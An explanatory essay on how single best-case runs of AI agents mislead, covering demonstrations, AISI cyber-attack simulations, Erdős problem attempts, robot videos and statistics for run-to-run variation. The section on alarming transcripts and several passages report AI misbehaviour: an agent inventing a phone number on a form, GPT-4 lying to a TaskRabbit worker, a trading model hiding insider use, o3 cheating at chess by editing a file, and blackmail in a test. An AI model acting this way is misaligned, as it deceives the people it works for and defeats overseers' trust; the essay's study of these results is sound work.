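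*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that sampling uniformly from an agent's recorded play selects situations according to how likely they are to appear. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes such a sample as reflecting the agent's "typical" behaviour. The sample shows how the agent usually spends its time, but it may leave out the few seconds that decide whether the agent succeeds.

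Sequeira and Gervasio's results suggest that viewers mistake selected moments for common ones. The researchers asked participants where each agent normally spent its time. After videos of the most favourable situations, the answers diverged from the truth by 0.70 for the overcautious agent and 0.60 for the one that avoided water, compared with 0.55 and 0.07 after videos of the most common situations. When participants saw only the least favourable situations, they underestimated the best agent and thought that all three agents had similar limitations.

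The video with one clip of each of six kinds had the same defect, though it was less obvious because the video showed the widest range of situations. Half of its clips showed situations that were rare or in which the agent was unsure what to do, and Sequeira and Gervasio think this led participants to underestimate the agents.

Summaries of important moments can also hide differences between agents. Amitai and Amir (2022) note in *I Don't Think So* that two agents may agree on which situations matter most and act identically in them. Their HIGHLIGHTS summaries will then look much the same, even if one agent is far better overall. Amitai and Amir's alternative algorithm runs two agents in parallel and looks for situations in which they would choose different actions. At each disagreement, the second agent follows its own choices for a few steps so that viewers can compare where the two choices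 lead. The algorithm keeps the disagreements that lead the agents to situations with the largest difference in value.

People were significantly better at identifying the superior agent with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS, and in a separate experiment the summaries were no worse at conveying how the agents' behaviour differed. This is a good reason for someone choosing between two agents to prefer the summaries to typical runs. But every clip shows a disagreement, even if the agents make the same choice 99% of the time, so people can't reliably judge from the summary how much they would notice the difference when using the agents.

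Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures for the agent's overall performance and telling viewers what the clips were chosen to show, though they tested neither remedy. Telling viewers about the selection might help, since investors in Koehler and Mercer's experiments allowed for selection when an advertisement made it obvious. The caption for a Pac-Man summary could be "the five most dangerous moments in 50 games", followed by the agent's average score.

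## Single long runs and best-case demonstrations in practice

Some of the best-known demonstrations of AI agents are single runs that lasted for days and cost thousands of dollars. Hardly anyone can afford to repeat such a run 96 times to estimate a success rate, so its defenders have to explain what a single run can show. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish an AI system's *capability*, its ability to do something, from its *propensity*, its tendency to attempt it. One genuine success is enough to prove a capability, but one run reveals very little about a propensity or a success rate, because both are rates.

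### The case for one expensive run

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for single runs. In an *open-world evaluation*, an agent attempts a long, messy task, usually in a real setting. People may help it past obstacles, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the logs.

They point out that only averages require large samples. A government that worries about automated cyberattacks needs to know the most an agent can do with plenty of money and some help. Methods that work today only under favourable conditions may soon work for everyone, and institutions need time to prepare before then.

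Benchmarks are a poor way to find the upper limit of an agent's ability. With hundreds of tasks, an evaluator can devote few resources to each. An agent may also fail because of a CAPTCHA or rate limit unrelated to the ability being tested. In a single run, a person can clear the obstacle and record the intervention. Benchmark scores can also overstate an agent's ability, because developers can train for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically.

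Cost is the weaker part of the argument, because a few runs may be affordable even when hundreds are not. Kapoor and colleagues write that nobody can feasibly repeat experiments costing $1,000 or $20,000 hundreds of times. But five runs of a $1,000 task would cost $5,000, and five successes would show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above about 55%. One success in one run shows only that it is above 5%.

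One failed run is weaker evidence that agents can't do a task than one successful run is that they can. In early 2025, Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, and the agent got stuck in one place for about 80 hours. Most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. The stream showed that the agent could get badly stuck, but not that it would on every run.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that when the success rate is low, one success may show that a task is feasible but be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They also accept that evaluators can't rank agents from single runs, because the variation between runs may be larger than the difference between two agents. They want evaluators who can afford it to report pass@k or the success rate per dollar alongside the best case.

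### An app in the App Store

In a single run of their own, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the publishing process, which involved certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can browse the web and work for long periods. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts, and the researchers told it that it was being evaluated.

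They started with two dry runs to find faults in the setup, and stopped both before submission to spare Apple's reviewers extra work. In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it went on sale.

The agent needed help five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' approval step or a scaffold crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it had received earlier. Kapoor and colleagues say that attributing the crash to the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call.

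The logs show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The result alone would not have shown this. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and a store screenshot had formatting errors.

The published run was the first complete one with the final setup, after dry runs that served as pilots, so its success deserves more weight than a success picked as the best of several attempts. But a single run can't show how often the agent would get through the forms or how often it would invent a phone number.

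The run cost roughly $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, at first every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. For at most about $500 in computing, the researchers could have done twenty more runs that stopped just before submission, as the dry runs did. These would have shown how reliably the agent gets that far, although Apple would still have reviewed the app only once.

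One success was enough to support Kapoor and colleagues' warning that agents may soon flood app stores with submissions. Because of this risk, they told Apple four weeks before publishing. A spammer doesn't need a high success rate if each attempt costs $25, but a developer who wants to leave an agent alone with a company's account does.

### One compiler, opposite verdicts

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a processor can run, has 100,000 lines of code, can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites he tried.

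The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, but they count as a sample of one run because each session built on the code left by earlier ones.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, explicitly wanted a best case. He was testing what models can "just barely achieve" to prepare for what they will later do reliably. He also lists the compiler's defects. The programs it compiles run more slowly than those compiled by GCC, the standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. By the end, new features often broke old ones. He tried hard to fix several of the defects but did not fully succeed.

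According to Kapoor and colleagues, enthusiasts saw the project as months of expert work compressed into days, while critics saw how far the compiler fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. The first issue a user filed in the project's public repository was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simplest program there is. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. A press report, *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, included both criticism and praise. It called the human supervision "babysitting", but added that a year earlier no model could have come close, even with that much help.

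People disagreed about the same compiler because some compared it with what earlier models could do and others with professional software, so more runs would not have settled the argument. Kapoor and colleagues propose stating before the run which ability it is meant to test. That seems right, and it requires no extra runs.

Repeating the run would show whether another two weeks and another $20,000 would produce a second working compiler. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that passed large test suites, but it couldn't build any large real program. He doesn't say how many attempts each model made, so part of the apparent progress from one version to the next could be due to luck, or to his own improvements to the tests and tools around the agents.

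### Three successes in ten attempts

Long tasks can be repeated if someone is willing to pay for the extra runs. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

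Several different headlines about these results would be accurate. "AI takes over a company network" describes the three successful runs, and "AI attack fails seven times out of ten" describes the other seven. "AI completes two-thirds of an attack" describes the average, but perhaps no single run. The three successful runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

With only ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 7% to 65%, which makes it hard to tell whether a later version has improved. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If both versions had the same success rate, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. Better evidence of improvement came from a simulated industrial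 control system called "Cooling Tower", which the April version had never completed and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

Press coverage can easily obscure how many attempts succeeded. The Decoder's headline, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, is true, but it leaves out that the model cleared Cooling Tower in only 3 of 10 attempts, which the article reports. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, on the April results, gave the number of successful attempts and described the model as less effective at complex attacks.

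A success rate of 3 in 10 may still be enough for an attacker. If attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Failures had no consequences in AISI's simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a defended network, a failed first attempt might get the attacker noticed and locked out. AISI therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them.

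AISI also plots the lowest and highest number of steps completed at each token budget, which is more informative than the average alone. But three of the older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that (a dashed line on the chart marks the change). Fewer runs tend to give a narrower range, by about a third here if the results are normally distributed, so those models could look more consistent at high token budgets even if they are not.

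### Two problems solved, or five

A correct proof is valid however many attempts preceded it, but the number of attempts matters for predicting how the AI system will do on the next problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator. They take this complaint from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that companies announce their successes but not their failures.

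In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems, and published proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check each step. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems, but the company didn't disclose how many. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* says only that OpenAI had tried "a bunch". The announcement would have been the same whether the ten successes came from 12 attempts or 1,000.

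A month later, the research organisation Epoch AI published a test that reported how many problems the models attempted as well as how many they solved. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other models solved none.

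Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying setups, but did not count them in the score. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |
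| 56 others | 0 of 172 attempts | |

(The remaining seven problems had fewer than two completed attempts each.)

Someone who saw only the five proofs would not know how much the model's success rate varied between problems. Four attempts suggest that the model usually proves problem 126. Its proof of problem 548 might have been lucky, since one success in three attempts is compatible with almost any success rate between 1% and 90%. The counts also don't isolate run-to-run variation, because budgets and setups varied.

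Even for the problems that the model always solved, no single proof was typical in every respect. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom sorted the six disproofs of problem 74 into three distinct arguments. The most expensive disproof cost almost six times as much as the cheapest.

The score of two also depended on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software tracked Astra's spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405 at the true prices. They admit in a footnote that this correction is imperfect, because Astra paced its work by a budget display that was wrong.

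The table shows how the results from AISI and Epoch AI would look as headlines. All four would be true.

| Headline | What its readers would miss |
|---|---|
| AI takes over a simulated company network | It failed in seven of ten attempts |
| AI fails in seven of ten simulated attacks | No earlier model had ever completed the attack |
| AI solves five open Erdős problems | It left 63 unsolved, and the attempts cost over $220,000 |
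| AI solves only 3% of open Erdős problems | It solved two of them in every attempt |

Building ten compilers at Carlini's price would have cost slightly less than the $220,000, which suggests that even expensive runs can be repeated.

Later results support Kapoor and colleagues' argument about early warning. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. A reader who had dismissed the first five solutions as rare luck would have been badly prepared for this. But the page lists solutions from outside Epoch AI without their failed attempts, so the success rate is again unknown. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* rightly calls such a result an "existence proof".

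### From a robot clip to a dependable robot

A best case gives more warning when the exceptional result takes longer to become ordinary. In robotics, this may take decades. Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, proposes as a rule that after a laboratory demonstration, a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine, such as 99.99%. The rule sums up his experience as a co-founder of iRobot and several other robot companies, and his slides contain no data to test it with.

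Performing well in one clip is much easier than reaching 99.9% reliability. A robot that handles 1,000 packages a day will fail 50 times a day at 95% reliability and once a day at 99.9%. A tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than once in a thousand, and a short video cannot contain that many.

A report by Epoch AI on what robots can do describes a Physical Intelligence demonstration in which a robot unlocked a door with a key. This was one of a series of household challenges with an average success rate of about 52%. If five tasks each had that rate, a video with one attempt at each would show five successes only 4% of the time. By contrast, roboticists told Epoch AI that robots picking and unloading goods in warehouses succeed over 99% of the time. Those tasks are simple, and a warehouse can be arranged around the robot.

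Viewers of robot videos have other reasons for suspicion besides the selection of takes, and each calls for a different remedy:

- With *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot remotely. The clip is then not a run of an autonomous system at all, and knowing the number of takes wouldn't help.
- *Editing* can remove pauses, resets and human help from a run. An uncut recording solves this.
- *Speed-up* makes a slow robot look quick. Epoch AI judged a robot from SkildAI that puts earphones into their case to be at least three times slower than a human, but couldn't be sure because the speed of the video varied.
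- *Staging* makes the task easier than it looks. In a Berkeley demonstration of furniture assembly, a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

An uncut, normal-speed recording of an agent doing an ordinary task autonomously can still be the only success in twenty takes, while a teleoperated clip may be the first and only take.

Teleoperation is hard to spot. Participants in Violette and colleagues' study bet on a robot arm without knowing that a person was controlling it. In Hsu's *A skeptic's guide to evaluating viral humanoid robot videos*, Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises viewers to assume that a robot is under remote control unless the company or paper explicitly says otherwise.

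An uncut, hour-long video from the company Figure avoided most of these problems. It showed a humanoid robot sorting packages, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Unlike the compiler project, this run repeated the same short task many times, so viewers could count the failures themselves. If the robot handled a package every 12 seconds, the hour would contain 300 attempts, enough to estimate a 95% success rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. But Figure could have recorded several hours and published the best. The attempts also used only one robot, one conveyor belt and a narrow range of packages, so they can't show how well the robot would perform elsewhere.

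Epoch AI calls this ability to cope with new objects and places *transfer*, and warns readers not to assume it unless someone has tested it. Viewers tend to assume it anyway. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, says that people who see a humanoid robot dance expect it to do everything a human dancer could do, and that many start-ups exploit this to raise money. Repeating the dance a thousand times would give stronger evidence that the robot can dance, but not that it can do everything else a human dancer can.

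### Transcripts chosen to alarm

Companies have a reason to show an agent's best run, while researchers who study the dangers of AI may have a reason to show its most disturbing one. Summerfield and colleagues at AISI make this criticism of research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't want.

They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers wrote down such impressive moments, but didn't work out how often a fitting combination would turn up by chance among all the signs she made. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and analysed every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" used 16 signs to beg for an orange, and that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right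 signs.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in some well-known AI examples. In 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot tell how much other help the model had. This is closer to teleoperation than to choosing the best take, because even an accurate count of attempts would not show what the human contributed.

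In another study, a model acting as a stock trader used an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers described the result as an existence proof and declined to estimate how likely such behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues approve of caveats like this, but observe that others tend to drop them when citing the work.

Publishing such transcripts is still useful, since one run can reveal a rare danger. Summerfield and colleagues accept that examples are informative and let readers judge the possible harm. Two of them, Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec, also co-wrote Kapoor and colleagues' defence of single runs. The two positions are compatible, since the defence concerns what agents can do, while Summerfield and colleagues are mostly concerned with what agents tend to do.

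Summerfield and colleagues' own evidence is also partly anecdotal. They discuss a selection of papers and write that "many" claims about scheming depend on anecdotes, but they don't count how many do. They acknowledge that most of the papers report how often the behaviour occurred, so part of their complaint is about which results get attention.

How often a behaviour occurs can change what an alarming transcript means. In one experiment, models played chess against a much stronger program and could cheat by editing the file that recorded the position. OpenAI's o3 tried to do so in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. Transcripts of the two models cheating would look equally bad, but o3's would show its usual behaviour in that experiment, while R1's would show an exception.

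A high frequency doesn't show that the behaviour is common in ordinary use, because researchers choose the situation as well as the transcript. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a test in which a model, playing a company's assistant, finds out that an employee is having an affair and blackmails him. Its designers acknowledged that they had put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. Even if the model blackmailed the employee in every run, this would be its typical behaviour only in that configuration. Summerfield and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish, with each striking example, how often the behaviour occurred and under exactly what circumstances.

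## How variation between runs should be reported

A presenter who has made several runs still has to decide how to report them. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a coding agent can replace commercial software for factory scheduling. In a *job shop*, each job consists of steps that need certain machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The best known schedule for one test problem, behnke16, took 412 time units. Ten sessions of the agent Claude Code, each asked to beat it, produced schedules of 404, 411, 415, 417, 419, 423, 430, 435, 450 and 479 units.

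### Five ways to report ten runs

The average of the ten results is 428. The table shows what else a report could say about them.

| Statistic | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 22 | How far from the average does a single run typically fall? |
| Standard error of the mean | 7 | How far is this average likely to be from the agent's long-run average? |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 412 to 444 | Which long-run averages are compatible with these runs? |
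| Range | 404 to 479 | What were the best and worst of these ten runs? |
| Full list | As above | What was the result of each run? |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs (22/√10). A report could therefore print "428 ± 22" or "428 ± 7", and both would be correct. Under the checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation it captures. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

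Readers can easily mistake a narrow confidence interval for consistent behaviour. If the researchers had run 1,000 sessions with the same standard deviation, the interval would run from about 427 to 430, and none of the ten schedules above would fall inside it. To show what a single run may do, a report needs the standard deviation, a tolerance interval or the list of individual results.

For ten runs, listing every result takes less space than explaining the other statistics, which readers can calculate from the list. The list can also reveal problems that a summary hides. Albrecht and colleagues list the sessions in two batches of five. The first batch produced the five best schedules and the second the five worst. A split this clean would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Three sessions in the second batch stopped by themselves after 4–7% of their time budget, and a fourth stopped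 because of a connection error. The standard deviation of 22 therefore reflects differences in both how well and how long the agent worked.

### Variation between tasks and within tasks

When a report covers several tasks, its results vary for two reasons: some tasks are harder than others, and the agent may succeed and fail at the same task. If p is the success rate on a task, the two parts of the variance are:

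V_between = variance of p across tasks

V_within = average of p(1 − p) over tasks

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

Agents A and B from the earlier example both average 50% over four tasks. Treating their observed success rates as the true ones gives:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
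|---|---|---|
| Success rates on the four tasks | 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.5 on each |
| V_within | (0 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/4 = 0.08 | 0.25 |
| V_between | (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25)/4 = 0.17 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ICC | 0.68 | 0 |

Most of agent A's variation depends on the task, so someone who knows the task can often predict the result, but knowing the task doesn't help with agent B. Other works use different names for the two parts of the variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), for example, calls them data variance and prediction variance.

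*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, describes two real tests with a similar contrast. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on checking logical arguments. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question than on the arguments, but less between attempts at the same question. From the averages alone, the models would seem to have handled both tests equally well.

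Agent A's ICC of 0.68 equals its outcome consistency score, but only because its average success rate is exactly one half. An agent that succeeds in 95% of its runs on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.81 and an ICC of 0, because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks. A low ICC can therefore mean that the agent is erratic or that the tasks are equally hard for it.

### The intraclass correlation of real agents

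In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) borrowed the ICC from psychology and medicine, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements agree. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. The last column of the table shows the chance that two runs of the same question have different outcomes, calculated as twice the within-task variance implied by their results.

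| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent than GPT-4o, with the greatest improvement in consistency on Level 3. But on that level, two runs of GPT-5 disagreed about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o, which mostly agreed because most of them failed. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) rose because GPT-5 answered some questions reliably and others hardly ever, which greatly increased the variance between tasks.

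This weakens their advice to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. Replacing agent A with one that succeeds 95% of the time on every task would lower the ICC from 0.68 to 0, which they would class as poor reliability, yet almost any user would want the replacement. They also recommend reporting the within-task variance, which avoids this problem.

On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, each model answered each of 50 questions 64 times. GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy (77%) and the lowest ICC (0.50), compared with 64% and 0.74 for GPT-4o with search. GPT-5 was less consistent, as two of its runs on the same question disagreed 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. But if GPT-5's success rates had varied between questions as much as GPT-4o's did, its ICC would have been 0.66, so most of the difference in ICC came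 from GPT-5's success rates varying less between questions.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend estimating the intraclass correlation (ICC) from 8 to 16 runs per task for simpler tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their estimates kept falling as they added runs. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the ICC fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Most of this decline seems to come from their formula. They calculate the variance between tasks from the observed success rates, which also vary by chance. This inflates the between-task variance by about V_within/T, where V_within is the variance between runs of the same task and T is the number of runs per task. For GPT-4o on Level 1, this inflation would produce ICCs of 0.64, 0.60 and 0.58 with two, four and eight runs, close to the reported values of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.59.

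Subtracting the extra term corrects this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues did so in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) for 16 models on 99 programming problems. With the correction, two or three runs per problem estimated the ICC almost as well as five. However, those models wrote each program in a single step, and agents that take many steps may need more runs.

### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

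Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the same split to the average score on a benchmark. If the tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, then with n tasks and T runs of each, the average has a variance of

V_between/n + V_within/(n · T)

More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose a tester can afford 40 runs and wants to know how well an agent does on tasks of this kind. If success rates vary as much as they do for A or B, the standard errors are:

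| How the tester uses 40 runs | Like agent A | Like agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks, 10 runs each | 21 points | 8 points |
| 40 tasks, 1 run each | 8 points | 8 points |

Even with endless runs of the same four tasks, the standard error for an agent like A would still be about 21 points. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

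Zhou and colleagues measured this limit. Endless repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Repetition helps more when an agent's results vary more between runs. For GPT-4o on GAIA's Level 3, the variances reported by Mustahsan and colleagues imply a limit of about 45%.

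If the claim is only about the tasks tested, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and ten runs of each of the four tasks estimate A's average on them with a standard error of 4.5 points. NIST calls an agent's performance on the tested questions *benchmark accuracy* and its performance on the wider set of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. More runs of the task shown in a demonstration give better evidence of whether the agent usually succeeds at it, but even fifty runs of one expense claim won't show that the agent can do office work.

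A common mistake is to pool all the runs as if each were a separate task. For A's 40 runs, this gives a standard error of √(0.25/40), or 8 points. The correct figure is 21 points for a claim about similar tasks and 4.5 points for a claim about these four. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals on their programming problems were about half the correct width for claims about similar problems and twice the correct width for claims about the problems tested. With correct intervals for similar problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to separate. Mustahsan and colleagues also print the pooled formula, but their reported intervals are much wider than it would give.

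Averaging over runs also does not reduce the effect of choices that stay the same in every run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes variation due to tasks, prompt wordings and repetitions, which shrinks with averaging, from the effects of the model, the temperature and the scoring method. If every run uses the same temperature, more runs won't show how the results depend on it. The paper recommends reporting such effects separately, next to the main result.

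Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, it always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, so its chance of being right on each question becomes either 0 or 1. V_within falls from 1/6 to 0, but V_between rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The ICC rises from 0.33 to 1, but the average score from one run per question is as uncertain as before.

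### What standards ask for

Official guidance on evaluating AI has only recently begun to cover how to report variation between runs. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. One of the draft's three parts covers how to analyse and report results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents.

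NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication on the statistics by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating benchmark or generalized accuracy and disclose their assumptions. It also shows how a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model, can split the variance into components and often give narrower intervals. These intervals depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

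The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in 2026. It advises evaluators to choose numbers of tasks and runs that balance statistical power against cost, but it doesn't specify those numbers. It gives more specific advice on tuning, which is that evaluators who adjust a prompt between runs should record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. A presenter who followed this advice would reveal the failed attempts during tuning that audiences usually don't see.

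The document does not cover tests of agents, but it says that much of its advice applies to them and refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues, among others. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Requiring reproducibility doesn't by itself settle how many runs are enough, because a fixed seed can reproduce a lucky run.

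Published practice seems to lag behind this guidance. Mustahsan and colleagues write that many agent benchmarks, including the original GAIA paper, report one run per agent without a confidence interval, though they don't give a count. In 2024, Miller called Meta's Llama 3 report a rare exception for including confidence intervals, but found that some were probably too narrow and others too wide.

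All this guidance is written for people who evaluate AI systems. A company that posts a recording of its agent at work can say that it isn't publishing an evaluation, so viewers need a disclosure short enough to fit in the caption.

### A disclosure for demonstrations

A presenter can show viewers how a run was obtained by reporting seven items. The table lists them for the best session in the job-shop study. That session used a problem with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, for which the best published schedule took 533,080 time units.

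| Item | The best job-shop session |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with default decoding settings, open-source tools, 4 processors and a five-hour limit |
| Runs made | 16: six with Opus 5 and ten with the smaller Sonnet 5 |
| Runs discarded, and why | None; one Sonnet 5 session that stopped without a schedule still counts |
| Selection rule | Best result |
| Position of the shown run | 527,000, the best of 16; the Opus 5 sessions had a median of 531,403 and a worst result of 533,386 |
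| Human help | None during the session; the researchers had set its target using an earlier interactive session |
| Cost | $10.07 and 102 minutes |

A caption could shorten this to "Best of 16 runs. Median with this model: 531,403. No human help during the run. Cost: $10." The run's rank among the others matters most here, because it shows that the record was not a fluke. Five of the six Opus 5 sessions beat the best published schedule, although one of the six had received code from an earlier session. On behnke16, only two of the ten sessions beat the record. A recording of the best session would look equally impressive for either problem, but on behnke16 it would not show how the agent usually performs against the record.

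Albrecht and colleagues' main table lists every recorded agent session on the problems in the paper, including those that failed or stopped early, along with the human input to each. They give similar detail about the programs that the agents wrote. They ran one of these programs and two commercial products three times each on ten large scheduling problems, using the same computer and time limit. The worst run of the agent's program beat the best run of either product on all ten problems, so choosing the best of the three runs could not have produced this result.

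They also report how often, in a later campaign, the program failed to reach the theoretical minimum. On two of the problems, one run in 34 succeeded. On two others, none of 58 runs and none of 23 runs succeeded. Someone who wants to solve a new problem this way therefore knows to expect many failures.

Even so, the list of "every run" leaves out work on other problems and on practice problems that the researchers generated to calibrate the tasks. The paper states this omission, but readers still can't tell how the agent did on those problems. The paper also gives a range and median for twelve behnke16 sessions "with the same task", but two of the twelve were assigned three problems each, which is a different configuration.

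Presenters who leave out runs should explain why and, if possible, estimate the effect on the results. Zhou and colleagues got no response to five of the 16,000 requests in their experiment, so they removed the affected problem for every model. They report that this changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 points. Mustahsan and colleagues instead counted timed-out runs as failures, because users would experience them that way. Either choice can be reasonable, but viewers can't judge it unless the presenter mentions it.

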